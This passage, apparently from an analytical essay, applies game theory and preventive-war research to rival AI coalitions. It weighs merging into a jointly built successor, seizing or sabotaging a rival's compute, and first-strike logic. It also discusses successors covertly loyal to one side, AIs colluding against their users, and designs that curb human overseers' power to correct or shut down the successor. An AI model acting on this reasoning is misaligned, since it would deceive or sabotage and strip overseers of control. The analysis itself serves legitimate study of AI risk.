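The usual starting point is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about agents that act for several parties. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. Harsanyi's theorem shows that every such policy maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, with weights that stay fixed, if the parties share beliefs about the world. Dai's formula for a merged AI has this form.

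The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a policy that serves only one party is also Pareto-optimal. Each party will compare the deal with the best it could get without one. For rival coalitions that alternative may be war, in which case the weights must give each coalition more than it expects to get from war.

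The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose within that range. For two parties, his solution maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. If the declining side gets a share x, and both sides value every additional share equally, they maximise

(x − 0.5) × (1 − x − 0.3)

where 0.5 and 0.3 are their war values today. The answer is 0.6, which splits the savings from peace evenly. If the declining side could make a war cost its rival 0.3 instead of 0.1, the rival's war value would fall to 0.1 and the answer would rise to 0.7. Completion time limits what such a formula can deliver. In a four-month merger, the rising side would break any agreement that gave its rival more than 59 percent, so the two would have to settle for slightly less than Nash's 60.

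A weighted sum can also lead the agent to give everything to one side, as in the paperclip example. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly, so that each extra share is worth a little less than the last and the agent can aim for a particular compromise.

Fixed weights stop being the best choice when the two sides disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can give both of them 27.

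Critch's general result, which Critch and Russell restate, is that a Pareto-optimal agent must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the agent has since observed, so influence moves towards the party that predicts better. The rule resembles Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising beliefs from evidence, but it changes how much weight the agent gives each party's goals.

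Suppose that the merged agent starts with weights of 60 for the declining side and 40 for the rising side. The rising side is 90 percent sure that a new kind of chip will work, and the declining side thinks the odds are even. If the chip works, the products are 60 × 0.5 = 30 and 40 × 0.9 = 36, so the weights become about 45 and 55. If it fails, they become about 88 and 12. By its own beliefs, the declining side expects an average weight of 67, and the rising side expects 50. Each thinks that it has the better of the bargain. (These weights equal the sides' actual shares if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the share.)

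Letting the weights change could also help when both sides are too confident of winning to accept any fixed split. They might still merge if the merger fixed a rule for changing the weights instead of the weights themselves, so that the successor could later test whose forecasts were right and shift the weights accordingly. Critch and Russell note that such bets help only if the parties remain willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. The test would have to come after the merger is complete, because a coalition that lost its bet while it still controlled its own hardware would have a reason to leave.

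The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already taken that into account. Real coalitions would have reasons to hide their beliefs. Critch notes that a party may misstate its beliefs, and may exaggerate its alternative to a deal to get a larger weight. A coalition might also share useful information in return for a larger weight, and so more influence over the successor. In each case, the parties would need some way to check each other's claims.

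### Checking what the successor will do

In the simplest merger, each AI shows the other its utility function. Today's AI systems have no utility function that anyone can read. They are large neural networks, and whatever goals they have are spread through billions of numbers. Leskelä suggests that if advanced systems are equally opaque, independently trained AIs could be worse than humans at assuring one another of their honesty, because humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living together.

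One reply is that a merger doesn't need an explicit formula. If each side can isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, they can train a successor on a combination of both parts' scores. Another reply is that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read, because transparency would bring them better deals. Leskelä considers this plausible in the long run but expects early systems to be poor at making commitments, even if they surpass humans in other ways. A system could also hide something in its surroundings before becoming transparent.

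Research on programs that read each other's code shows that transparency can make cooperation stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose the players submit programs, and each program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. If either player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so neither gains by changing. A program called DupocBot can cooperate without requiring identical code. It looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate when they can search through long enough proofs, although this seems circular because each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

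Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study games between programs that lack full access to each other's code. They prove that if each player can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent, transparency doesn't change the possible stable outcomes of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Testing a program from outside has this weakness, because the program may behave well on the tests and differently elsewhere. In their experiments with partial transparency, players cooperated more when programs had more information about each other.

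The danger in a merger is that the successor passes every inspection but secretly favours one side. Building the successor jointly helps, because both coalitions can watch the whole process and neither has to trust code that the other wrote earlier. Watching may still not be enough. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists among the practical obstacles the need to show that the displayed code actually governs an agent's behaviour.

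Language models can already read simple strategies written as code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better. But the programs were Python scripts written by people, far easier to read than a neural network, and few were meant to fool a reader. In other games in the study, models wrote the programs and could read their opponents' code. Only the models that the researchers told to deceive often wrote programs mainly to mislead, and they gained little by it.

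Verification doesn't have to be perfect. *freeing thucydides* argues that rivals will accept some doubt if the deal is much better than the alternative. The compute example gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the declining side thinks there is a probability q that the successor is secretly loyal to its rival, in which case the declining side gets nothing. It still prefers a merger with weight x to fighting today if (1 − q) × x is more than 0.5. With an immediate merger at 60 percent, it can tolerate a q of up to about 17 percent. With a merger at the highest workable weight, the limit is about 15 percent after four months and only about 5 percent after six. A longer inspection may reduce the declining side's doubt, but the delay also reduces how much doubt it can tolerate.

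### Secrets too dangerous to show

An inspection can reveal information that a coalition can't safely share. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is the second's vulnerable point. The first country would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it holds back while it has to guess. Inspectors sent to assess the second country's army would also learn where the vulnerable point is.

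A country may refuse to let a rival inspect its army, even when the army is strong, because the inspection would reveal how its defences work. If the rival thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low settlement offer, and a country with a strong army goes to war. Both would have preferred a settlement based on the true odds of winning. An AI coalition would be in a similar position if its rival could not assess its strength without learning how its defences worked.

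DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a program that reveals its secret only if the other side's program does the same and is bound to carry out the agreed deal. Otherwise, the program punishes the other side. They prove that with such programs the parties can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it, including deals that avoid all waste. Ordinary disclosure, in which a party reveals its secret first with no assurance of how the other will respond, cannot guarantee this.

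Two programs that each wait for the other could go on checking each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by making each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, using a shared random signal to coordinate when this happens. A cheat can therefore occasionally exploit the program. They suggest that AI systems might put the idea into practice by each placing a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only the agreed decisions to the originals. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

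The box would have to be secure against both coalitions, and each would need to trust whoever built it. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the transparency that their results assume. They add that independently trained systems may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate in advance. Rival coalitions are unlikely to meet this condition, since their developers may have been competing from the start.

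### Demands that do not fit together

Verification doesn't determine which weight the two sides should choose. In the compute example, both would prefer an immediate merger to war if it gave the declining side between 50 and 70 percent. Suppose the declining side binds itself to accept no less than 65 percent, and the rising side binds itself to accept no less than 45. These demands add up to 110 percent, so the two sides fight, even though both would have preferred many possible deals to war.

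Clifton and colleagues classify this as miscoordination, one of three main causes of wars that leave both sides worse off. The other two are private information and the inability to commit to peace. Better disclosure and stronger commitments can solve those two, but they do not prevent incompatible demands, because each side may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. A side that can bind itself more firmly may also be tempted to demand more. Clifton and colleagues warn that partial improvements in the ability to commit could make conflict worse in this way, because they also make threats more believable.

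They suggest that commitments could include a fallback. Each side would commit to its first demand but agree to use a second bargaining procedure if the two demands clash, and a third if necessary. For instance, coalitions could agree in advance to use the Nash bargaining solution. The declining side has less time to arrange this than its rival, because each round of bargaining delays the merger's completion.

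A merger also fails if a side does not regard war as a loss. Clifton and colleagues mention agents that value harm to their rivals for its own sake, and agents that would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept less than they had demanded. They think the extreme cases are unlikely. Milder spite would still matter, because a side that takes some satisfaction in harm to its rival would lose less from war, so the merger would have to be completed sooner for the agreement to survive.

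### Coalitions that humans must be able to correct

A coalition aligned with human interests may have human partners who insist on being able to correct or shut down its AI systems. If these partners can correct the successor, they can also change its weights, so the merger is no longer binding and the other side has little reason to accept it.

The two coalitions could design the successor so that correcting it requires the consent of both. The aligned side's overseers could then stop it from changing its goals, but they couldn't repair a mistake unless their former rival agreed. The coalitions could instead let either side pause the successor but not alter it. That would protect people from some errors, but each side could use the pause as a threat. An aligned coalition would have to decide how much protection against its own mistakes it would give up to avoid a war.

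*freeing thucydides* is more optimistic about human consent. It argues that as armies and economies become automated, the AIs proposing a deal will be ones that political leaders already trust to run critical functions, and the leaders need only believe that the deal is better than the alternative. That may be true, but the leaders would then be relying on AIs to judge an agreement among AIs. Duclaux and colleagues worry about this kind of cooperation because many safety methods depend on AI systems checking one another, and systems that can read each other well may collude against the people who use them. If developers limit what AIs can learn about each other to prevent collusion, they would also make a merger slower and harder to verify.

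### Which ability comes first

AIs may not yet be able to complete a merger when power starts to shift. Clifton and colleagues argue that early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors, examine an opponent's inner workings or foresee the conflicts they could get into. Such systems might be little better than humans at solving commitment problems. Even systems that could build more transparent successors might choose not to, because the work would take time and diverting effort to it could cause them to fall behind.

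The time needed to learn how to merge counts towards the completion time. If the coalitions in the compute example needed five months to develop the techniques and four months to use them, the total would be nine months. The declining side would then strike at the start, even though a four-month merger would have satisfied both sides if the techniques had been ready. The order in which the abilities arrive therefore matters as much as whether a merger is possible in principle. Clifton and colleagues give reasons to fear the dangerous order but do not estimate how likely it is.

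*freeing thucydides* gives some reason to think the gap could be short. According to the post, the AIs that negotiate and enforce a settlement may not need superhuman intelligence, as long as people trust them and the alternatives are bad enough. The two sides also do not have to settle everything in one bargain, since small agreements can lead to larger ones. A verified pause on growth would be a natural first agreement, because it needs less technical skill than a merger and keeps the odds from shifting while the two sides learn how to merge. The pause would have to begin while the declining side could still punish a breach.

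## Seizing resources, sabotaging a rival, and attacking before others merge

If a merger would take too long and the rising side refuses to pause, the declining side can seize some of its rival's resources or sabotage its rival's growth, both of which are less drastic than starting a war. The table applies both actions to the compute example, in which the declining side starts with 60 units and doubles them every 12 months, while the rising side starts with 40 and doubles them every 4 months. The last column gives the longest the merger could take without giving the declining side a reason to strike.

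| What happens today | Declining side's chance of winning straight afterwards | Its chance after 12 months | Longest workable merger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.27 | 7 months |
| The declining side seizes 15 units | 0.75 | 0.43 | 8 months |
| The declining side destroys 20 of its rival's units | 0.75 | 0.43 | 8 months |
| The rising side's doubling time goes from 4 to 8 months | 0.60 | 0.51 | 28 months |

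### Seizing resources

Seizing 15 units immediately raises the declining side's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.75. A year later, its chance is about 0.43, compared with 0.27 if it had done nothing. It can also demand more in an immediate merger, where both sides would now accept any weight for it between 65 and 85 percent rather than fight. But the seizure does not change how fast either side grows. The declining side's chance of winning is back to 0.60 after six months and falls by 0.32 over the year, almost as much as it would have without the seizure. The seizure therefore adds less than a month to the time that a merger can take.

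The rising side has some reason to tolerate this. If it fought back straight after losing the 15 units, it could expect only 15 percent of the stake, but after a year it would have a 57 percent chance of winning. It has much less reason to wait if it expects more seizures. By taking 15 percent of all computing power every six months, the declining side could keep its rival's share between 25 and 40 percent indefinitely. The rival would control about 32 percent on average, barely more than the 30 percent it could have expected from a war before the first seizure.

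*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models how far such a series of seizures can go. In each period, one state takes whatever share of a territory it chooses, and its rival either accepts this or goes to war. If the rival fights at once, its odds depend on what each side held before the seizure, because the first state has not had time to turn its gains into military strength. If the rival accepts, it starts the next period weaker. The first state therefore takes as much as it can without making its rival prefer war.

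When a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the size of each grab is

c × (1 − δ)

where c is the victim's loss from war as a share of the whole stake and δ is the discount factor. With c at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the grabber takes 1 percent of the territory in every period until the victim has nothing left. If territory had no effect on military strength, the grabber would take 10 percent at the start and then stop. The link between territory and power makes the victim more stubborn about each grab, but it also means that the grabs don't end. Political scientists call these salami tactics, and they work because nobody believes a threat to start a war over a thin enough slice.

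The outcome depends on how much territory adds to a state's strength. If a small gain in territory greatly improves a state's odds of winning, the side that starts out larger gradually eliminates the smaller one, or very nearly does. If the same gain improves the odds only a little, a side that loses territory keeps most of its strength and soon becomes willing to fight for what it has left, so the two sides end up with roughly equal shares almost wherever they started. For AI coalitions, the danger of a spiral would depend on how much military advantage an extra data centre brings. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to the square of its computing power, seizing 15 units would raise the declining side's chance from 0.69 to 0.90.

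Fearon's peaceful result also requires that one side can seize as little as it likes. The more a victim cares about the future, the less it will tolerate losing in any one period. If territory comes in lumps, a patient enough victim will fight rather than give up a single lump. War then follows whenever the other side would rather fight than accept the present division. Computing power comes in lumps, such as data centres, and some AI coalitions might care a great deal about the distant future, so they might go to war over seizures that states would tolerate.

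### Sabotage and agreed slowdowns

Destroying 20 of the rival's units has the same effect on the odds as seizing 15, and it wears off just as quickly. Sabotage does more to make a merger possible if it slows the rival's growth. When the rising side doubles every 8 months instead of every 4, the 12-month power shift falls from about 0.33 to about 0.09. A 12-month merger then works if the declining side's weight is between 50 and 61 percent. But the slowdown has to last. If the rising side recovered after six months and resumed doubling every 4 months, power would shift by 0.21 over the year, which is slightly too much for a 12-month merger.

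Even the victim, the rising side, may be better off than in a war, because it would get at least 38 percent from this merger, compared with 30 percent from fighting today. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, makes a similar argument about states: by weakening a rising power in a limited conflict, a state can avoid a preventive war that would be worse for both. Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, argues that even minor fighting that settles nothing can help, because it reduces the gains from a preventive war. Both states would like to give up such fighting for good, but they recognise that doing so might lead to a preventive war.

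If the rising side agreed to double every 8 months, the odds would change just as they do under sabotage, but nobody would have to destroy anything. The agreement would still slow total growth, leaving the two sides with 233 units between them after a year instead of 440. Coalitions that care mostly about the distant future would hardly mind this delay.

As with an early merger, the rising side would agree to the limit only under threat. A threat of sabotage may be more believable than a threat of war, since the declining side would lose less by carrying it out. Some strategists have proposed that states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. Like any pause on growth before a merger, the limit would have to last until the merger is complete, and the declining side would have to notice a breach in time to respond.

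States have sometimes accepted such limits. Chadefaux describes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States agreed to limit a navy that was on course to overtake Britain's. Carrying out the treaty involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, the European Coal and Steel Community placed French and German production under a shared authority, which could fine members but could not force them to obey. Its monitoring was still valuable because it would give early warning of a breach, and the rules were so precise that nobody could pass off a lasting breach as an accident. Coalitions would find it harder to write rules this precise for AI research.

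### What seizure and sabotage can cost

Sabotage may provoke the war that the declining side hoped to avoid, and because it warns the rival, that war may go worse for the declining side than a surprise attack would. If the terms were the same, the declining side would lose nothing by trying sabotage first, because it was ready to fight anyway. Suppose a surprise attack would be worth 50 percent to the declining side and a retaliatory war only 40 percent, while successful sabotage would give it a weight of 56 percent in a merger. Sabotage is then better than a surprise attack if the chance of retaliation is below about 37 percent.

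Seizure and sabotage also reduce the total the two sides can share. A year after the seizure of 15 units, they would have 350 units combined instead of 440, because the seizure moves hardware to the side that grows more slowly. If the declining side had destroyed 20 units instead, the total would be 280. These losses matter little to a coalition with a long horizon if growth makes up for them, but a great deal if the attack damages something that nobody can rebuild.

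Lost trust is a particular problem for a side that wants to merge with its victim, because the rising side would have to build a successor with a coalition that had just secretly damaged its systems. Just before a 12-month merger is complete, the rising side could expect 38.5 percent from a war. If the merger gives it a weight of 44 percent, it will back out when it sees more than about a 12 percent chance that the successor is secretly loyal to the saboteur.

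Limited hostile action can sometimes make trust easier, though. A declining state cannot easily tell whether a rising one is friendly or only pretending until it is strong enough to stop. Yoder argues in *Hedging for Better Bets* that limited containment, short of war, reduces the rising state's incentive to send dishonest signals, so its friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of its intentions. This argument fits open restrictions better than secret sabotage, because the rising state has to know about the containment to respond to it.

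A rival that expects sabotage can also prepare by growing faster beforehand. If sabotage doubles the rival's doubling time, a rival that has already sped up from 4 months to 3 will end up at 6 months instead of 8. Power then shifts by 17 points in a year instead of 9, which leaves very little room for a 12-month merger.

Becoming better at sabotage can leave a state worse off, as Schram (2020) shows in *When Deterrence Fails*. In this model, a rising state decides how much to invest in new capabilities without knowing exactly how good its rival is at limited attacks. If the rival seems bad at them, the rising state may hold back, because a large investment might provoke a full preventive war. If the rival seems good at them, the rising state expects a raid instead and may invest more. Schram suggests that this could help explain why Saddam Hussein risked keeping weapons inspectors out of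 Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. In 1998, the United States had responded to similar behaviour with only four days of bombing. Publicly known skill at sabotage can also make a state more predictable, so it can no longer bluff about going to war. An AI coalition might therefore do better to hide how well it could sabotage its rivals, although this would make it harder to threaten them into a slowdown.

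### When a merger threatens an outsider

With three coalitions, two can merge and leave the third facing a much stronger opponent. How much this hurts the outsider depends on how strength affects the chance of winning. Suppose the three are equally strong, so each would have a 1/3 chance in a war of all against all. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, the merged agent has a 2/3 chance against the outsider, which keeps its 1/3 chance. If it is proportional to the square of strength, the odds are 2² to 1², or 4 to 1, in the merged agent's favor, and the outsider's chance falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

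The square rule is an example of increasing returns, in which doubling a side's strength more than doubles its odds. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, finds that two of three players will form an alliance against the third if and only if the contest has this property. The weaker players tend to join forces against the strongest. A declining coalition could therefore offset its decline by merging with another weak one instead of attacking.

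A merger between rivals could turn a rising side into a declining one. Suppose the rising side has 40 units and two weaker coalitions have 35 and 25. Under the square rule, it would have a 46 percent chance of winning a three-way war but only a 31 percent chance against the other two once they merged. It would then have a reason to attack before they finished merging, even though it was growing faster than either of them.

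A merged agent could be more dangerous to an outsider than an alliance with the same resources. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) reviews models in which each ally puts less effort into a fight than it would alone, because it has to share the prize and would rather leave the fighting to its partner. As a result, two players gain nothing by allying against a third unless they fight more effectively together than apart. A merged agent has no partner to rely on and doesn't have to divide the prize, so it may not hold back in this way.

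Small coalitions have particular reason to worry about being left out. Bloch describes a model by Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook in which any group with more than half of all resources can take the rest. A country survives only if some group would lose its majority without it. If three coalitions hold 30 percent each and a fourth holds 10, any two of the larger ones have a majority. No majority depends on the fourth, so it doesn't survive. The small coalition might gain by acting early to acquire something that makes it necessary to others.

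### Attacks on alliances that are still forming

An alliance takes time to become effective, and its target can attack in the meantime. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, model two prospective allies and a common enemy. In each period, the allies try to bring the alliance into force and succeed with probability r. If they fail, one of them offers the enemy a share of what is in dispute, and the enemy accepts or attacks. An attack blocks the alliance. Once the alliance is in force, the enemy has to settle for less.

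The allies can buy the enemy off if they can offer it enough beforehand. In the notation used earlier, with p as the enemy's chance of winning, c as its loss from war and Δ as the amount by which the alliance will reduce that chance, the enemy attacks an unfinished alliance if

r × w × Δ > 1 − p + c

This is the strike condition for two sides, with r added because the shift in power may not come in the next period.

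When two of three equal coalitions merge under the square rule, the outsider's chance of winning falls by about 13 points. If fighting would lose it 0.1 of the stake, the formula implies, as a rough guide, that it attacks when r × w is above 5.75. With w at 50, the outsider does not attack as long as the merger's chance of completion in each period is below 11.5 percent. Just above that level, the probability of war jumps from zero to about 88 percent, because the partners will probably not finish in the first period and the outsider will then attack. The risk falls as the chance of completion rises further, and at 90 percent the outsider has only a 10 percent chance of getting an opportunity to attack. A merger that is likely to finish quickly therefore gives the outsider a stronger reason to attack but less chance of doing so in time, which is one of Benson and Smith's explanations for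 why new alliances so rarely provoke preventive wars.

Allies also avoid wars by limiting an alliance's power or forming it more slowly. Benson and Smith cite the 1990 negotiations, in which the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO. The Soviet Union received concessions that included large loans, and limits on troop numbers made the change less threatening. In a 2022 summary of their work, they add that even a purely defensive alliance may provoke an attack, because the enemy will have fewer ways to coerce its members once the alliance protects them. For the same reason, a merger meant only to keep both partners safe could alarm an outsider.

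Merging slowly offers much less protection when the long-run future is at stake. With w at 1,000, the outsider has a reason to attack if the merger has even a 0.6 percent chance of being completed in each period. The partners could try to finish before anyone could respond, but they would probably need to do so in secret. If the outsider suspected a secret merger, it might attack without waiting for proof.

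They could instead invite the outsider to join. States that form an alliance cannot easily guarantee their enemy a share of every future settlement, but two merging coalitions could build such a share into the successor's goals. In the example, the outsider could expect about 23 percent from fighting today, so if it trusted the merger it would accept any higher weight in those goals, leaving up to 77 percent for the other two. If they excluded it, they would have an 80 percent chance of winning a later war, but they would suffer losses in that war and risk an earlier attack. Bloch notes that many models favour an alliance of everybody because it wastes nothing on conflict, so economists must explain why universal peace does not always prevail. For AI coalitions, part of the explanation might be the time needed to inspect a successor on behalf of three rivals.

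### Members who change sides

A coalition's decline also gives its members a reason to leave. Suppose one member controls 10 of the declining side's 60 units and would receive a sixth of whatever its coalition won. Ignoring losses from the war itself, it can expect about 4.5 percent of the total stake from a fight after 12 months. If it joins the rising side today and its units then grow at that side's pace, the rising side's chance of winning after a year increases from 73 to 80 percent. Both therefore gain from the switch if the new member receives more than 4.5 percent of the stake but less than about 7 percent.

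The declining side's odds would immediately fall from 60–40 to 50–50, and its remaining members would have more reason to leave too. It might therefore fight while it still has partners, or offer them a larger share to stay. It could also merge internally first, so that no member could take its resources elsewhere.

Alliances between states give some idea of how reliable partners are. Bloch reports an early estimate that only 27 percent of allies kept their commitments. Later researchers put the figure nearer 75 percent, after accounting for the exact circumstances in which each treaty required help. According to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, members of 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815 later fought each other. Shifts in power within a coalition can undermine its settlement, but a strong defeated enemy that wants revenge can keep the winners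 united. A rising rival might do the same for a declining coalition if its members fear the rival more than they hope to gain by joining it.

### When the leader attacks instead

A side does not have to be in decline to gain from striking first. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future will contain one superintelligent AI or several, and their answer depends on whether the first powerful AI can disable the others before they can defend themselves. In their lag-attack-defence model, one AI starts to develop before another. Each then needs the same amount of time to become capable of acting, and further time to prepare an attack or a defence. The leader's attack succeeds if

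attack time < lag + defence time

The lag gives the leader a head start, so it can win even if attacks take somewhat longer to prepare than defences. If the lag averages 60 units of time, and preparation averages 6 for an attack and 3 for a defence, the leader is almost certain to succeed. If the lag averages 15, an attack 30 and a defence 3, its chance is about 0.3 percent. The laggard is in a much worse position, because its attack can succeed only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time, and the leader may attack first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the laggard to usually defend itself.

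In the next version of the model, each AI weighs its chances and what it has to gain or lose. The leader still usually attacks, unless a failed attack would bring a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is more cautious, because it is less sure of winning and more afraid that someone else will strike first. Having more rivals also favours defence, since an attacker must defeat all of them to end up alone. So merging might not make two laggards safer. They could pool their defences, but the leader would have one opponent to defeat instead of two.

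In the compute example, this model and the theory of preventive war both predict that the declining side will attack, because it is also ahead. Their predictions differ when the leader is growing faster. Suppose the leader has 60 units and doubles them every 4 months, while the laggard has 40 and doubles them every 12. The laggard's chance of winning falls from 0.40 to 0.14 in a year. It could expect 30 percent from fighting now but at most 24 percent from a deal in a year, so the theory of preventive war predicts that it will strike if it cares enough about the future. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would expect the leader to strike if its attack could be ready in time.

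The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about what an attack can achieve. In the lag-attack-defence model, a successful attack disables the victim permanently, a completed defence stops every later attack, and timing alone determines which happens. A leader that is sure to win and loses little by fighting has no reason to accept much less than everything, and a laggard that is sure to lose gains nothing by striking, however fast it is declining. In the models of preventive war, either side might win and both lose something by fighting, so the leader can often do better by making a deal. The laggard may also have a good enough chance of winning to make a strike worthwhile.

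Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the AIs do not bargain and that a single encounter decides the outcome. They defend the first assumption by arguing that a laggard has no reason to make concessions to a leader that would still gain by attacking afterwards. A merger would remove this problem, but the laggard would need to complete it before the leader was ready to attack.

Their model therefore seems most useful for the period just after a second coalition appears, when the new coalition has few defences and the leader might disable it in one attack. Once both coalitions could survive a first strike and retaliate, the leader would gain less by attacking, and a coalition that was losing power would have more reason to fear waiting.

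## Laboratory experiments with people

Political scientists and economists have tested the theory of preventive war by paying students to bargain in pairs while one of them grows stronger. In most of these games, the rising player proposes how to divide some money, and the declining player accepts or fights. Fighting costs both of them something, and the declining player's odds of winning are best at the start. People fight more often when the theory predicts they will, but the difference is much smaller than it predicts.

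### Removing only the commitment problem

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, kept the power shift in place and varied whether there was a commitment problem. Two players bargain over 10 points in two stages. The rising player proposes a division in the first stage and confirms it in the second, and nobody receives points until then. If the declining player fights in the first stage, each player gets 5 points, minus 2 for fighting. If it fights in the second, the rising player gets 7 and the declining player 3, again minus 2 each. The declining player therefore gets 3 points from fighting in the first stage but only 1 from fighting in the second.

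In some rounds the computer holds the rising player to its first proposal. The theory then predicts that the rising player will ask for 7 points and the declining player will accept the other 3. In other rounds the rising player can change its proposal, and the theory predicts that it will end up demanding 9. A declining player who foresees this should fight at once for 3 points instead of waiting for 1. The rising player then also gets 3 points, 4 fewer than when it is held to its first proposal.

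Quek found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Hiding each player's cost of war from the other made no significant difference. When the rising player could change its proposal, the theory also predicts no difference, because it predicts war whether or not the costs are hidden.

Quek's game is a reasonable small-scale model of a contest over the long-run future, because the rising player has nothing to hand over before power shifts. The binding version resembles an instantaneous merger. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) also isolated the commitment problem experimentally in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, randomly assigning subjects to the conditions that produce it and studying how they bargained.

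### A longer future

Researchers usually find that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. The theory of preventive war predicts the opposite when power is shifting. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested this with 72 students. After each round, half of them had a 30 percent chance of playing another and half had a 70 percent chance. The expected number of further rounds, which is w in the strike condition, was therefore 0.43 or 2.3. The declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 70 percent to 30 percent after the first round. If the players fought, each lost a fifth of one round's pie, and the winner took the whole pie in every later round.

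The theory predicts that the rising player will make an acceptable first offer with the short future, and that the declining player will reject any first offer with the long one. Each student played every other student in the session twice, in two full rounds. In the first round, declining players rejected about the same share of first offers in both treatments. In the second, they rejected 63 percent with the long future and 51 percent with the short one, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

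Low offers explain part of the conflict when the future was short. A declining player should have held out for 73 percent of the first pie, but the average offer was only 63 percent, even the second time through. The effect of the future's length is clearer among offers of 70 percent or more. Declining players rejected 61 percent of these when the future was long and 35 percent when it was short.

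The effect grew as the students gained experience. Tingley also had students in a game theory course play the long version before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who played after the lecture seemed somewhat more likely to reject first offers, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. If better strategic understanding does move people towards the theory's prediction, capable AI systems might strike more readily than students do. McBride and Skaperdas also found more conflict when the future was longer, in an independent experiment based on a different model. But a w of 2.3 is far below the values in the thousands that AI coalitions might have, so these results support the direction of the effect but give little evidence about its size.

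### Power shifts, costs and promises

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran seven versions of a two-stage game with 470 students in Nanjing. Each stage has a pie of 10 tokens. The rising player offers a share, and the declining player accepts or fights for all 20 tokens. In the basic game, a fight costs each player 5 tokens, and the declining player's chance of winning falls from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second. Fighting in the first stage therefore earns the declining player 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player can give at most 10 tokens in the first stage and will have no reason to give any in the second, so the theory predicts war every time.

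| Version of the game | Subjects | Value of fighting at once, in tokens | Predicted rate of early war | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic game | 80 | 11 | 100% | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift (70% to 30%) | 80 | 9 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Binding offers for both stages | 70 | 11 | 0% | 44.3% |
| Conversation before each round | 80 | 11 | 100% | 28.9% |
| Same partner in all 20 rounds | 80 | 11 | 100% | 37.4% |
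| War costs each player 9 tokens | 40 | 7 | 0% | 26.8% |
| War costs each player 1 token | 40 | 15 | 100% | 71.8% |

The smaller power shift should have eliminated war, but it reduced the rate of war by only about 16 percentage points. The cost of fighting mattered much more. When war was expensive, it had almost disappeared by the later rounds.

Declining players had good reason to fear the second stage. In the basic game, rising players offered an average of 8.3 of the first 10 tokens, but only about half a token of the second 10. They could announce what they planned to offer in the second stage, but these announcements had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought.

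Making the second offer binding reduced the war rate by 12 percentage points. The reduction would probably have been larger if the offers had been higher. A declining player could expect 11 tokens from fighting, but 42 percent of the binding offers came to less than that in total. Declining players fought after 60 percent of these low offers and after 32 percent of the offers that were high enough to match what they could expect from fighting.

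In theory, the rising player should keep all the savings from a binding deal. In the experiment, binding deals barely changed the rising player's average earnings but raised the declining player's from 10.2 tokens to 11.8. If AI coalitions divided the savings this way, a declining side would have more reason to merge than the theory predicts, and a rising side would have less.

Talking reduced war more than binding offers did, even though players were free to break their promises. Many pairs seem to have agreed to split the 20 tokens evenly, either by giving the declining player all of the first pie or by halving both pies. When offered half the first pie, declining players fought 66 percent of the time without a conversation and 31 percent of the time after one. I would be wary of expecting the same from AI coalitions, because the effect depends on people feeling bound by what they have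 said, or at least on others believing that they do.

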